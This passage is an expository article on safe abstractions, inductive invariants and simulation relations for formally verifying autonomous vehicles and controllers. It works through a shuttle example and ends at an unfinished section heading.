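# Safe abstractions of continuous-time environments for verifying autonomous systems

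## The controller, its environment and the need for a simpler model

A safe abstraction is a simplified model of the physical world that lets engineers prove that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery drone, is safe. The model leaves out most of the physics but still allows every movement that a realistic model would allow, so a safety proof that covers all behaviour of the simple model also covers the realistic one. Safe abstractions are part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that every possible behaviour of a system meets a stated requirement. Hsieh (2023) gave a general definition of safe abstractions in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, and applied them to ground robots, drones and cars that steer by camera.

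An autonomous vehicle is difficult to verify because its software runs in discrete steps while the vehicle moves continuously. Tools for checking software handle discrete steps well, but the vehicle's motion follows equations that engineers can often simulate and rarely solve.

### Why test-driving is weak evidence for rare failures

The obvious alternative to a proof is to drive the vehicle a long way and count the accidents. How long a way is a matter of arithmetic, which Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked through. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a vehicle fails with probability F on each mile, it completes n miles without failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that its fatality rate is no worse than the human one, testers need an n so large that a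 vehicle with exactly the human rate would get through without a death only 5% of the time. That gives about 275 million miles, or twelve and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and a single death along the way pushes the requirement up. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would occupy the same fleet for some 400 years. (Hsieh cites the 8.8 billion as the distance needed to show that autonomous vehicles match human drivers, but it answers this question about precision.)

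Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Their successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Road data are now strong evidence about injuries, but they remain thin for deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, and even with no deaths at all, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles required.

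The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that tend to fail while a product is still being developed. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) identifies two, a constant failure rate per mile and independence between miles, and points out that software updates and changing surroundings can violate both. Miles driven with last year's software may therefore not show how safe the current version is. Waymo uses its crash data as a check after the fact, and bases the decision to release a new version on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

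Some failures occur only under a rare combination of circumstances. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a car with three sensible components: a planner that draws a path, a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed, and a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its path near an obstacle. When the car has to turn tightly from a low speed to merge into traffic beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit keeps it from following the planned curve, so it drifts towards the barrier. The safety system brakes, the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An earlier analysis traced the behaviour to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths. Tests of each component alone would pass, and a test of the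 whole car would catch the fault only if it included that manoeuvre.

A proof can cover all such combinations at once, but it must include a description of how the world responds to the program's commands, because the program by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. A command to turn the wheels by ten degrees can be harmless or fatal, depending on the speed, the road and what is beside it. Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, conclude that exhaustive testing is impossible because there are infinitely many possible conditions, while a proof holds for all the conditions in the environment model and for no others.

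### Two parties that move in turn

Hsieh's framework separates the controller from its environment. The controller, which Hsieh calls the "reactive module", is the software that reads measurements and issues commands. The environment is everything outside the controller that determines its next measurements, including the vehicle's own motor, brakes and tyres as well as the road and the weather. This division separates the software, which engineers can read line by line, from the parts they know only through physics and measurement.

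Four groups of variables describe the combined system.

- Percepts are what the controller reads, such as the vehicle's position.
- Commands are what the controller sends out, such as a steering angle or a destination. Hsieh calls them "feedback".
- Latent variables are facts about the environment that the controller cannot see, such as the wetness of the road.
- The controller state is the software's own memory, such as the mode it is in.

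A state of the whole system consists of values for all four groups, plus a marker for whether the controller or the environment moves next. The controller moves first. It reads the percepts and its own state, then updates that state and issues a command, leaving the percepts and latent variables unchanged. The environment then takes the command and produces new latent variables and new percepts, leaving the command and the controller state unchanged, which completes the round. Because neither changes the other's variables, it is possible to examine the two kinds of move separately later.

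Real cars keep moving while their software computes, but modelling computation and movement as alternating steps is a reasonable idealisation because computation is much faster. This idealisation was standard long before Hsieh. For decades, computer scientists have studied reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to their surroundings instead of computing one answer and stopping. Hybrid input/output automata extended similar models to components that also change continuously. Hsieh builds on both lines of work.

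A transition relation lists the allowed moves of one party. It is the set of allowed pairs of state before and state after one step. For the environment, an entry has the form

((l, p), c, (l′, p′))

and means that from latent values l and percepts p, under the command c, the environment may go to l′ and p′. The prime marks a value after the step. For the controller an entry (s, p, s′, c′) means that in state s, on reading p, it may go to state s′ and issue c′.

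A relation can pair one starting state with many possible successors, which is called nondeterminism. Modellers use it to represent what they do not know. If nobody knows how far a car will skid, for example, the relation can include every distance from zero to some maximum. Nondeterminism differs from randomness because the model assigns no probabilities to the outcomes, and a proof must cover all of them, however unlikely.

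A run is a sequence of such moves from an allowed starting state, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it after finitely many moves. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. It is specified by a set of safe states, and the system has the property if every reachable state is in that set. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018), a survey of systems that mix digital and physical change, equivalently requires that no reachable state is unsafe.

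### A vehicle that shuttles between home and work

Hsieh illustrates the definitions with a vehicle on a straight line. Home is at position 0 and work is at position 100. The controller reads one percept, the position *pos*, and issues one command, the target position *tgt*. It stores one of two modes, going home or going to work. The environment has one latent variable, a clock *clk*.

While going to work, the controller sets the target to 100 as long as the position differs from 100. When the position equals 100 exactly, it switches to going home and sets the target to 0. While going home, it keeps the target at 0 until the position equals 0 exactly, then switches to going to work and sets the target to 100. The vehicle starts at home in the mode of going home, so the controller first switches it to going to work.

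The environment model imposes three conditions on each step:

- *clk* < *clk*′
- if *tgt* = *pos*, then *pos*′ = *pos*
- if *tgt* ≠ *pos*, then 0 ≤ (*pos*′ − *pos*) / (*tgt* − *pos*) ≤ 1 + ρ

The first two conditions require that time advances and that a vehicle already at its target stays there. The fraction in the last condition is the distance covered divided by the distance that remained, so it is 0 if the vehicle did not move and 1 if it arrived exactly. The number ρ (rho) is the largest allowed overshoot, here 0.05, so a vehicle that sets out from 0 towards 100 may be anywhere between 0 and 105 after one step. These three conditions are the only physics in the model, which leaves out mass, speed, acceleration and friction.

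Hsieh gives the following run, which obeys every rule.

| Who has just moved | Position | Target | Clock | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | going home |
| controller | 0 | 100 | 0 | going to work |
| environment | 105 | 100 | 0.1 | going to work |
| controller | 105 | 100 | 0.1 | going to work |
| environment | 100 | 100 | 1 | going to work |
| controller | 100 | 0 | 1 | going home |
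| environment | 0 | 0 | 10 | going home |

In its first step, the vehicle travels 105 units of distance in 0.1 units of time. If the units are metres and seconds, it averages 1,050 metres per second from a standing start, about three times the speed of sound. It then takes 0.9 seconds to move back 5 metres. Finally, it travels 100 metres in nine seconds, which would be plausible for a car if it did not have to stop suddenly at the end. Hsieh notes that the run is unrealistic because the model requires time to move forward but does not limit how much or how little.

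The model also permits the opposite absurdity. The fraction may be 0 at every step, so the vehicle can stay at position 50 forever while the clock runs. No safety property on positions rules this out, because the vehicle does nothing unsafe by failing to arrive. Eventual arrival is a liveness property, which would need a different proof.

Although the model is strange, it keeps the vehicle between −5 and 105. The controller turns the vehicle round only at exactly 0 or exactly 100, so each trip covers 100 units and overshoots by at most 5. Corrections after an overshoot only bring the vehicle back towards its target. If the safety property is that the vehicle stays inside a fence enclosing this stretch, the system satisfies it, even in runs where the vehicle travels faster than sound.

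### Two proofs that meet in one model

The safety guarantee should apply to the detailed model of the physical process, which engineers call the plant. Here the plant is a set of differential equations or a simulator. Proving directly that the controller is safe with the plant is usually infeasible. The equations of motion rarely have a closed-form solution, and sensors add to the difficulty. Hsieh calculates that a colour camera with only 224 by 224 pixels can produce about 10^362,000 different images.

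The strategy splits verification into two proofs that share a simple model of the environment. The first proof shows that the controller is safe when it interacts with this model. It usually relies on an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that contains the initial states and that no step leaves. The second shows that the simple model can do whatever the plant can do in a step. It uses a simulation relation, which matches states of the plant with states of the simple model. If both proofs succeed, every run of the controller with the plant corresponds to a safe run with the simple model, so every run with the plant is safe.

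A model that covers the plant in this sense is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the plant and possibly more. Chen and Jiang build such models for a car at a crossing with one pedestrian. One of their rules merges two models that differ only in when events can happen, by keeping the earliest possible start and the latest possible end. The merged model covers both originals, along with some behaviour that belongs to neither.

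This is why the supersonic shuttle does no harm in itself. Impossible runs give the safety proof more cases to cover, but they don't weaken a proof that succeeds. A possible run that the model leaves out would do harm. Suppose that a real vehicle is still rolling forwards when it reaches 100 and the controller sets the new target 0. The vehicle briefly moves away from its target, perhaps to 102, and the fraction is then (102 − 100) / (0 − 100) = −0.02, which the model forbids. A safety proof based on the model would not apply to that vehicle, even though position 102 is well within the range that the model allows on other occasions.

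Two extreme models show why we need both a proof that the controller is safe in the model and a proof that the model covers the real vehicle's behaviour. In the first model, the vehicle never moves. Any controller is then safe if the starting position is safe, and the proof takes one line, but no vehicle that drives behaves like this. In the second, anything can follow any command. This model covers every possible plant, but no controller is safe in it because the vehicle may jump through the fence at the first step.

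Useful models lie between these extremes. A safe abstraction is a model for which both proofs succeed, and such models are hard to find because allowing more behaviour makes it easier to cover the plant but harder to prove safety. A model that allows too much behaviour can contain unsafe runs that the plant never produces, in which case the safety proof fails even though the vehicle is safe. Hsieh explains that, in practice, engineers may start from a model that suits the safety proof and find that the real environment does not conform to it, or they may build a model from observed behaviour and find that it cannot guarantee safety.

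## Inductive invariants of the closed loop

A controller and an environment that act on each other form a closed loop, which can run forever. Exploring its runs step by step therefore proves safety only up to the depth searched. Hsieh gives the example of DRONA, a programming framework for groups of robots, whose checking tool explores the states reachable within a given number of moves. An inductive invariant removes this limit by reducing a claim about whole runs to a claim about single steps.

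Let Safe be the set of safe states. A set of states Inv is an inductive invariant for Safe if it meets three conditions:

- Every starting state is in Inv.
- Every state in Inv is also in Safe.
- Every step that begins in Inv ends in Inv.

We can prove by induction that such a set guarantees safety. In any run x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the state x₀ is in Inv because Inv contains every starting state. If xₙ is in Inv, then xₙ₊₁ is too, because no step leaves Inv. Every state of the run is therefore in Inv, and so is safe. Since this holds for any run of any length, all reachable states are safe.

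### True properties that are not inductive

An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. It is inductive if, in addition, every step from a state that satisfies it, reachable or not, leads to another state that satisfies it. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, illustrate these definitions with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after reaching 3. "The counter is never 5" is an invariant of this system, but it is not inductive, because it allows the value 4 and the next step turns 4 into 5. "The counter is between 0 and 3" is inductive, and it implies that the counter is never 5.

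The condition on steps applies to every state in Inv, including states that no run reaches. This makes the check practical, because it doesn't require finding the reachable states first, but it also means that a true property can fail the check. Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, its set of reachable states. Hsieh points out that this set can be too complex to write as a formula, so engineers look for a simpler set that contains it and lies inside the safe states.

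### Four proof obligations

In Hsieh's framework the controller and the environment alternate, so the condition on steps splits in two. Hsieh also introduces an auxiliary predicate, Aux, which is an extra fact that the controller guarantees at the end of its turn. The result is a theorem with four proof obligations, and a system that meets all four is safe:

1. **Start.** Every starting state is in Inv.
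2. **Safety.** Every state in Inv is safe.
3. **Controller step.** If the controller moves from a state in Inv, the new state is in Inv and satisfies Aux.
4. **Environment step.** If the environment moves from a state that is in Inv and satisfies Aux, the new state is in Inv.

The environment's proof may assume Aux because the environment moves only immediately after the controller. A badly chosen Aux cannot make an unsafe system pass verification. If Aux is stronger than what the controller guarantees, the proof of the controller step fails, and if it is too weak, the proof of the environment step fails.

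The controller and the environment each change only their own variables, so engineers can check the controller step without considering the physics and the environment step without considering the software. If they rewrite the controller, they do not need to recheck the environment step as long as the new version still guarantees Aux. The environment step is also the main test of whether a proposed environment model is a safe abstraction.

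Each obligation has the form "whenever A holds, B holds", which is false exactly when some values of the variables make A true and B false. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, can search for such values. With T_c and T_e for the transition relations of the controller and the environment, and primes for values after the step, the four queries are:

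- Init ∧ ¬Inv
- Inv ∧ ¬Safe
- Inv ∧ T_c ∧ ¬(Inv′ ∧ Aux′)
- Inv ∧ Aux ∧ T_e ∧ ¬Inv′

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and Init describes the starting states. If the solver finds all four formulas unsatisfiable, the safety proof is complete. If it finds one satisfiable, it normally returns values that satisfy it. For the last two formulas, these values describe a single step that leaves Inv or breaks Aux.

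### Proving the geofence

The shuttle between home at 0 and work at 100 may overshoot its target by up to 5% of the distance that remained. Suppose the safety requirement is that the shuttle stays between −6 and 106. This requirement can serve as Inv, and Aux can be the statement that the target is either 0 or 100.

The vehicle starts at 0, inside the fence, and every state in Inv is safe because Inv and the safety requirement are identical. The controller doesn't change the position, and each of its rules sets the target to 0 or 100, so only the environment step remains to be checked. The largest overshoot follows the longest trip, which runs from one end of the fence to the far stop. From −6 to 100 is 106 units, so the vehicle can end up 5.3 units past its target, at 105.3. From 106 towards 0, it can reach −5.3. Both positions are inside the fence, so the environment step also preserves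 Inv, which completes the proof.

Hsieh states the general condition that, for a fence from a to b and a maximum overshoot ρ, both stops must lie between (a + ρb)/(1 + ρ) and (ρa + b)/(1 + ρ). The lower bound comes from a vehicle at b heading for a stop s, which can get as far as s − ρ(b − s). This position is at least a exactly when s is at least (a + ρb)/(1 + ρ). For the fence from −6 to 106, the stops may lie between about −0.67 and 100.67.

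Without Aux, the environment step would have to hold for every possible target. A solver could then return a counterexample in which a vehicle at 0 has a target of 1,000, since the model allows that vehicle to travel to 1,050. Requiring the target to be inside the fence would not be enough, because a vehicle that leaves −6 for a target of 106 can reach 111.6. The proof must include information about which targets this controller issues.

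Adding "the target is 0 or 100" to Inv itself would not work either. Hsieh's starting states leave the target unrestricted until the controller first moves, so the start obligation would fail. An invariant could avoid this by requiring the target to be 0 or 100 only when the environment is about to move, which is logically equivalent to using Aux.

### A safe fence that fails the induction

With a tighter fence, from −5 to 105, the system is still safe because the shuttle never leaves this stretch, but the fence is no longer inductive. It contains the position 105, and Aux allows the target 0, so the model permits a step to 105 − 1.05 × 105 = −5.25, which is outside the fence. Hsieh's condition would require both stops to lie between about 0.24 and 99.76, and neither does.

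No run of the shuttle has position 105 and target 0 at the same time. When the vehicle overshoots to 105, it is still heading to work, and the controller keeps the target at 100 until the vehicle is back at exactly 100. The solver cannot take this into account because its query describes one step and nothing before it. So if the step fails, either the system is unsafe or Inv includes states that never occur.

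Moving the fence out to about 5.27 units beyond each stop would make it inductive, but the fence is a requirement and the engineers may not be free to move it. They can strengthen the invariant instead, by adding what they know about the mode:

- When the vehicle is going home, its position is between −5 and 100.
- When it is going to work, its position is between 0 and 105.

Aux has to become more specific too. It now states that the target is 0 when the vehicle is going home and 100 when it is going to work.

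The start obligation holds because the vehicle begins at 0 in the going-home mode. The safety obligation holds because both ranges lie between −5 and 105. The controller step has four cases, and in each the new target matches the new mode, as Aux requires.

| Before the controller moves | After it moves | Why the position is still in range |
|---|---|---|
| going home, position not 0 | going home, target 0 | same position, same range |
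| going home, position 0 | going to work, target 100 | 0 is between 0 and 105 |
| going to work, position not 100 | going to work, target 100 | same position, same range |
| going to work, position 100 | going home, target 0 | 100 is between −5 and 100 |

For the environment step, let d be the remaining distance to the target, which is negative once the vehicle has passed it. On the way home d is the position, and on the way to work it is 100 minus the position. In both modes the invariant requires d to be between −5 and 100, so one calculation covers both. A step covers a fraction f of the remaining distance, where f is between 0 and 1.05, and leaves d′ = (1 − f)d, which lies between d and −0.05d. If 0 ≤ d ≤ 100, then d′ is at least −5 and at most d. If −5 ≤ d < 0, then d′ is between −5 and 0.25. Every environment step therefore preserves the invariant, which proves the tighter bound.

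The old version of Aux would not have been enough here, because it allows a vehicle going home from −5 to have the target 100, and that vehicle could reach 105.25.

### Neural networks as controllers

Separating the two steps matters most when the controller is a neural network. SMT solvers handle large networks poorly, and specialised tools for analysing networks usually cannot handle the environment. Zhou and Tripakis link the two steps with a "bridge predicate", which combines the roles of Inv and Aux. In their example, a network controls the counter, with output 1 for "reset" and −1 for "add one". They show that a predicate about the output alone cannot work, because it can only restrict the output to 1 or −1, which does not rule out the network adding one at 3 and taking the counter to 4. The predicate has to relate the output to the count, just as the tighter fence needs a target tied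 to the mode.

Their algorithm finds such predicates automatically for a given invariant. It begins with the whole invariant as one region and uses a network analyser to bound the network's outputs there. An SMT solver then checks whether the environment can leave the invariant under any outputs within those bounds. If the check is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the region into smaller ones and tries again. In the case studies, it reached a conclusive result within seconds for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking the controller and environment as a single formula exceeded the one-hour limit for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

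In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) use the same division to prove that a car with a neural controller never leaves a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor measures the car's sideways position to within 0.25. Their proof needs only one fact about the network. If the current reading x and the previous reading y are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the correction c that the network adds to the sideways velocity must satisfy |c + 2x − y| < 1.25. This condition works as an auxiliary predicate, though it isn't called one, and it involves neither the wind nor the road.

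An inductive invariant shows why those numbers are enough. If the road extends 3 units either side of its centre line, "the car is on the road" is not inductive, since a car in the middle may be moving sideways fast enough to leave at the next step. The invariant therefore needs a second condition, that position plus sideways velocity plus wind speed is strictly between −2 and 2. The next position is this sum plus the change in the wind, so it stays within 3 units of the centre. After the correction, the new sum consists of the controller's deviation, which is below 1.25, and sensor errors of at most 0.75, so it is again below 2 in size. As with the shuttle, the property of interest can be proved only together with a stronger one.

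### Who supplies the invariant

Hsieh makes the substantial assumption that the invariant is already known, and searches only for an environment model that preserves it. In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) lists inductive invariants among the inputs that textbook descriptions of verification omit, and observes that people often have to provide at least their general form.

For vehicles, the insight is usually physical. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, consider a train at position p with speed v that must stop before position e. The safety requirement e − p > 0 is not inductive, because a fast train one metre short of e is still safe but can no longer stop. With braking power B, the invariant that works is

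e − p > v²/(2B),

which requires more room than the braking distance. Their tool, CESAR, derives this formula by considering a train that does nothing but brake. If even that train overruns, no other choice could have saved it. The tool also works out when the controller may accelerate. With acceleration A and at most T seconds until the next decision, the condition is

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

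The first two terms are the distance the train covers before the controller can react, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T one second, the invariant requires more than 200 metres, and accelerating requires more than 241. Braking forever is not always the best strategy, so for other systems CESAR also considers strategies that switch between actions a limited number of times.

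*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) gives a more general invariant of this kind for controllers with a fixed control period. The invariant is that the plant will remain safe for the rest of the current period and that an acceptable command will still be available at the end of it.

Given a good invariant, the rest of the proof can in principle be automated for a large class of systems. Platzer and Qian (2026) prove in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* that an algorithm is certain to find a proof if the plant has polynomial differential equations, bounded sets of states and a time limit on each step, and if the environment step holds robustly. Robustly means roughly that motion from anywhere in the invariant, including its edges, goes strictly inside it as soon as time passes. The result allows starting points on the edge of the invariant, where a numerical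 method has no margin for error. Most of the difficulty then lies in finding the invariant, although the algorithm may still be slow.

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to guess invariants. A solver or proof checker tests every guess against the proof obligations, so the method is sound even when the model is unreliable, and a wrong guess only wastes time. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software and continuous motion. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the paper's five difficult test problems, which include a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear plant. The combined system proved all five, each on a budget of 24 dollars, but only two when it worked from a full list of its failed attempts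 instead of a running summary.

One of the five problems concerns a forest department that must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals at irregular intervals but cannot remove any. The minimum numbers alone do not make an inductive invariant, because too many animals of either species can set off a cycle that later takes a population below its minimum. Like the engineer's tighter fence, the invariant in the machine's proof is stronger than the requirement. It adds upper limits, set at the populations where births and deaths balance. From anywhere below those limits, the department can top both species up to the balance point, where they stay until the next intervention.

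Larger collections of problems give a better idea of how often this works. They mostly use barrier certificates, which are functions B that are at most 0 on the starting states, positive on the unsafe ones, and never increase from one step to the next. The states where B is at most 0 then form an inductive invariant. For continuous motion, a condition on derivatives replaces the comparison between steps. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2025) collects 100 systems with up to eight state variables. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of them from a single prompt, and 90 when it could consult solved examples and receive counterexamples from solvers. Some of the problems are easy. In one two-variable system, each step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of what it was, so a disc of suitable size around the origin is an invariant.

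In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) made a harder collection of 105 problems, some of which ask for stability instead of safety, and verified 81. They required exact proofs. On the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools could handle, those tools reported 19 successes, but only 11 passed when the team checked them without numerical tolerances or other relaxations. On one problem, all four SMT solvers failed. Two could not handle a cosine, another could not handle the unbounded state space, and the last ran out of time. A language model then wrote a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, and the checker accepted its third attempt.

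These results make Hsieh's assumption of a known invariant more reasonable than it was in 2023, at least for systems with a handful of variables. The assumption is still needed because all of these tools require known equations for the plant to find an invariant, whereas Hsieh uses the invariant to find an environment model. Searching for both together is harder, since every change to the invariant also changes which environment models are acceptable.

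## When a simple environment covers a detailed one

The other half of the safety argument is a proof that the model can do everything the plant can do. A simulation relation lets us prove this by checking single steps, much as an inductive invariant does for safety.

The idea began with ordinary programs. In an unpublished memo of 1970, the computer scientist Robin Milner noted that programmers often store data in an efficient but unnatural form while still thinking in terms of the natural one. For example, they may store a logical formula as a string of symbols instead of a tree. To prove that the real program works, Milner matched its states with those of "the ideal program that never got written". *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces the handwritten memo and quotes Milner's student Davide Sangiorgi, who thought the technique was strong because its checks are local. The prover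 writes down the pairs of matching states and checks each pair separately.

### Three conditions on pairs of states

The plant and the model share their percepts and commands, but the plant usually has many more latent variables. Let (h, p) be a state of the plant with hidden values h and percepts p, and let (l, p) be a state of the model. A relation ~ between plant states and model states is a simulation relation if it meets three conditions:

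1. Related states have the same percepts. If (h, p) ~ (l, q), then p = q.
2. For every starting state (h, p) of the plant, the model has a starting state (l, p) with (h, p) ~ (l, p).
3. If (h, p) ~ (l, p) and the plant can go from (h, p) to (h′, p′) under a command c, then the model can go from (l, p) to some (l′, p′) under the same command, with (h′, p′) ~ (l′, p′).

If such a relation exists, the model simulates the plant and is an abstraction of it. "Simulates" here refers to this relation, not to running a simulator. Milner also used the word in the opposite direction, with the real program simulating the ideal one.

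In Hsieh's example of a skidding car, the plant's hidden values might include the depth of water on the road, which the model leaves out. The relation can then pair every depth with the same model state, and the third condition holds as long as no depth produces a skid longer than the model allows.

Hsieh's dissertation states the first condition backwards. As printed, it requires any two states with the same percepts to be related, but the proof that follows uses the version above. The difference matters when the model has latent variables of its own. Suppose both the plant and the model include speed, but the controller reads only position. The printed condition would relate a car travelling at 20 metres per second to a stationary car at the same place, and the third condition would then require the stationary car to match the moving one.

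### Why safety carries over

The proof assumes that a simulation relation exists and that the controller is safe with the model. For any run of the controller with the plant, it builds a corresponding run of the controller with the model. After every move, the two runs have the same percepts, command, controller state and turn, and their environment states are related.

- **Start.** Condition 2 supplies a starting state of the model with the same percepts. The controller's starting state and the initial command can be the same in both runs, because neither depends on the environment.
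- **Controller move.** The controller reads only the percepts and its own state. The percepts are equal by condition 1, so any move that the controller makes with the plant is also possible with the model. The move changes neither environment, so their states remain related.
- **Environment move.** Both environments have the same command, because the controller has just made the same move in both runs. Condition 3 then supplies a step of the model that ends in a related state with the same new percepts.

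By induction, the second run can follow the first for any number of moves. Every state in the second run is reachable with the model, so it is safe. Hsieh defines safety in terms of the percepts and the controller state, which are the same in both runs, so the run with the plant is safe too.

The proof fails if the controller uses an input that is not among the percepts, such as a rain sensor that the engineers forgot to list. The controller could then behave differently in the two runs even though their percepts are equal. For the last step to hold, the relation must also preserve any latent variable that the safety requirement mentions.

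Only the model has to be a formula that a solver can handle. The plant can be any set of steps, including those of a simulator whose code nobody has analysed. Someone still has to establish condition 3 for the plant, which is usually the hard part.

We can show in stages that a simple environment covers a detailed one. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, notes that simulation is a quasi-ordering, meaning that every system simulates itself and simulations can be chained. If a crude model covers a medium one and the medium one covers the plant, the crude model covers the plant.

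### Models that only leave variables out

Finding a simulation relation between two arbitrary environments is difficult, so Hsieh concentrates on a case where the relation is obvious. The plant has all the latent variables l of the model, plus some extra ones r. Each plant state (l, r, p) is related to the model state (l, p), which is the same state with r dropped. Condition 1 holds automatically, since dropping r does not affect p. Two checks remain, which together form a projection test:

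- If (l, r, p) is a starting state of the plant, then (l, p) is a starting state of the model.
- If the plant can go from (l, r, p) to (l′, r′, p′) under a command c, then the model can go from (l, p) to (l′, p′) under c.

When formulas describe the plant too, an SMT solver can do both checks. It looks for a starting state or a step of the plant that the model does not allow. If it finds neither, the model is an abstraction of the plant.

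A model can fail this test and still be an abstraction, for instance because it has a latent variable that the plant lacks. Suppose the model includes a flag recording whether the car has ever skidded. Engineers can add this flag to the plant, making sure it influences nothing else, and then apply the test. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, proved that whenever a simulation relation exists, adding such "history variables" to the detailed system can make each of its states determine the matching state of the simple one.

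The projection test also allows engineers to combine abstractions. If two models have the same latent variables, their conjunction is the model that allows exactly the steps that both models allow. With the extra variables dropped, every plant step is a step of the conjunction if and only if every plant step is a step of both models. Engineers can therefore check a model one clause at a time.

Combining two models can guarantee safety when neither does so alone. In the shuttle model, two clauses together keep the shuttle inside the fence. One keeps a vehicle in place once it has reached its target, and the other limits the overshoot of a vehicle that has not. Without the first clause, a vehicle at its target could jump anywhere, and without the second, a vehicle still on its way could do the same.

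Hsieh's result on conjunctions depends on the projection test and does not hold for simulation relations in general. For example, suppose two models allow any movement, but one always sets a latent variable to 0 and the other always sets it to 1. If the plant has no such variable, each model simulates the plant through a relation that ignores the variable. Their conjunction allows no steps, because the variable cannot be both 0 and 1. The projection test excludes this case by requiring the variable to have a definite value in the plant.

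### Giving the shuttle a velocity

Hsieh applies the test to a slightly more realistic shuttle, whose environment has a velocity *vel* as an extra latent variable. The vehicle starts at home with velocity 0, and each step obeys three rules:

- 0 < *clk*′ − *clk* ≤ ΔT
- *vel*′ = κ (*tgt* − *pos*)
- *pos*′ = *pos* + *vel*′ (*clk*′ − *clk*)

Each step now lasts at most ΔT, and the vehicle moves at a constant velocity during it. The gain κ (kappa) determines the vehicle's speed for a given distance to its target.

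Both environments start at the same position, so the first check is immediate. For the second, the clock advances in every plant step, as the model requires. If the vehicle is at its target, the velocity is 0 and the vehicle stays there, which satisfies the second clause of the model. In all other cases, substituting the velocity into the last rule and dividing by *tgt* − *pos* gives

(*pos*′ − *pos*) / (*tgt* − *pos*) = κ (*clk*′ − *clk*).

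The right-hand side is between 0 and κΔT. The model allows fractions up to 1 + ρ, so the plant passes the test if κ ≤ (1 + ρ)/ΔT. With an overshoot ρ of 0.05 and steps of at most 0.1 seconds, the gain can be at most 10.5. At a gain of 12, the vehicle could go from 0 to 120 in one step when its target is 100, and the solver would return a step like this as a counterexample.

At the limit of 10.5, the plant can reproduce the first trip of the supersonic shuttle, from 0 to 105 in a tenth of a second, but not the next step of that run, which takes 0.9 seconds. A gain of 0.2 is closer to a real car, with a top speed of 20 metres per second on a 100-metre trip, although it still reaches that speed instantly. The same safety proof covers both vehicles and every gain in between.

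### What does not carry over

An unsafe run of the model may be spurious, meaning the plant cannot produce it. Suppose the shuttle has a gain of 0.2 and the fence runs from 0 to 100. The plant covers at most 2% of the remaining distance in a step, so it never overshoots or leaves the fence. The model allows an overshoot of 5%, so it has a run that goes straight from 0 to 105. Setting ρ to 0 removes this run and makes the fence an inductive invariant. The plant still passes the projection test because its gain is below 10.

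A stronger invariant was enough for the tighter fence earlier, but it cannot rule out a run that the model allows, so the model has to change.

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, automated such changes for discrete systems. Their method generates a first model from a program's control structure, looks for a counterexample in it, and refines the model if the counterexample is spurious. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended the method to systems with continuous variables, where it is harder to tell real counterexamples from spurious ones, in *Abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement in model checking of hybrid systems*. Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017) point out in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* that much of the earlier work assumed exact knowledge of which states a system can reach, and that this knowledge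 is rarely available when the states are continuous.

Engineers usually cannot prove arrival this way either. In some runs of the model the shuttle reaches exactly 100, but with a gain of 0.2 the plant never does, because each step leaves at least 98% of the remaining distance. After a minute of full-length steps the shuttle is still about half a millimetre short, and it never turns round because the controller reverses it only at exactly 100.

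If the vehicle arrived in every endless run of the model, it would also arrive in every endless run of the plant. Loose models rarely guarantee arrival, and the shuttle model does not, because it lets the vehicle stand still forever. Requiring some minimum progress in each step would make the model fail the projection test, because the plant's steps can be arbitrarily short. Lynch and Vaandrager leave liveness out of their theory for simplicity and refer to other work that adds separate liveness conditions.

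Properties of dropped variables are lost as well. With a gain of 0.2, the shuttle never exceeds 20 metres per second, but the model has no velocity variable, so this limit cannot be stated in it. Calculating an average speed from the positions and the clock would not help, because the model allows a trip of any length to take any positive amount of time.

### A braking car without a speed

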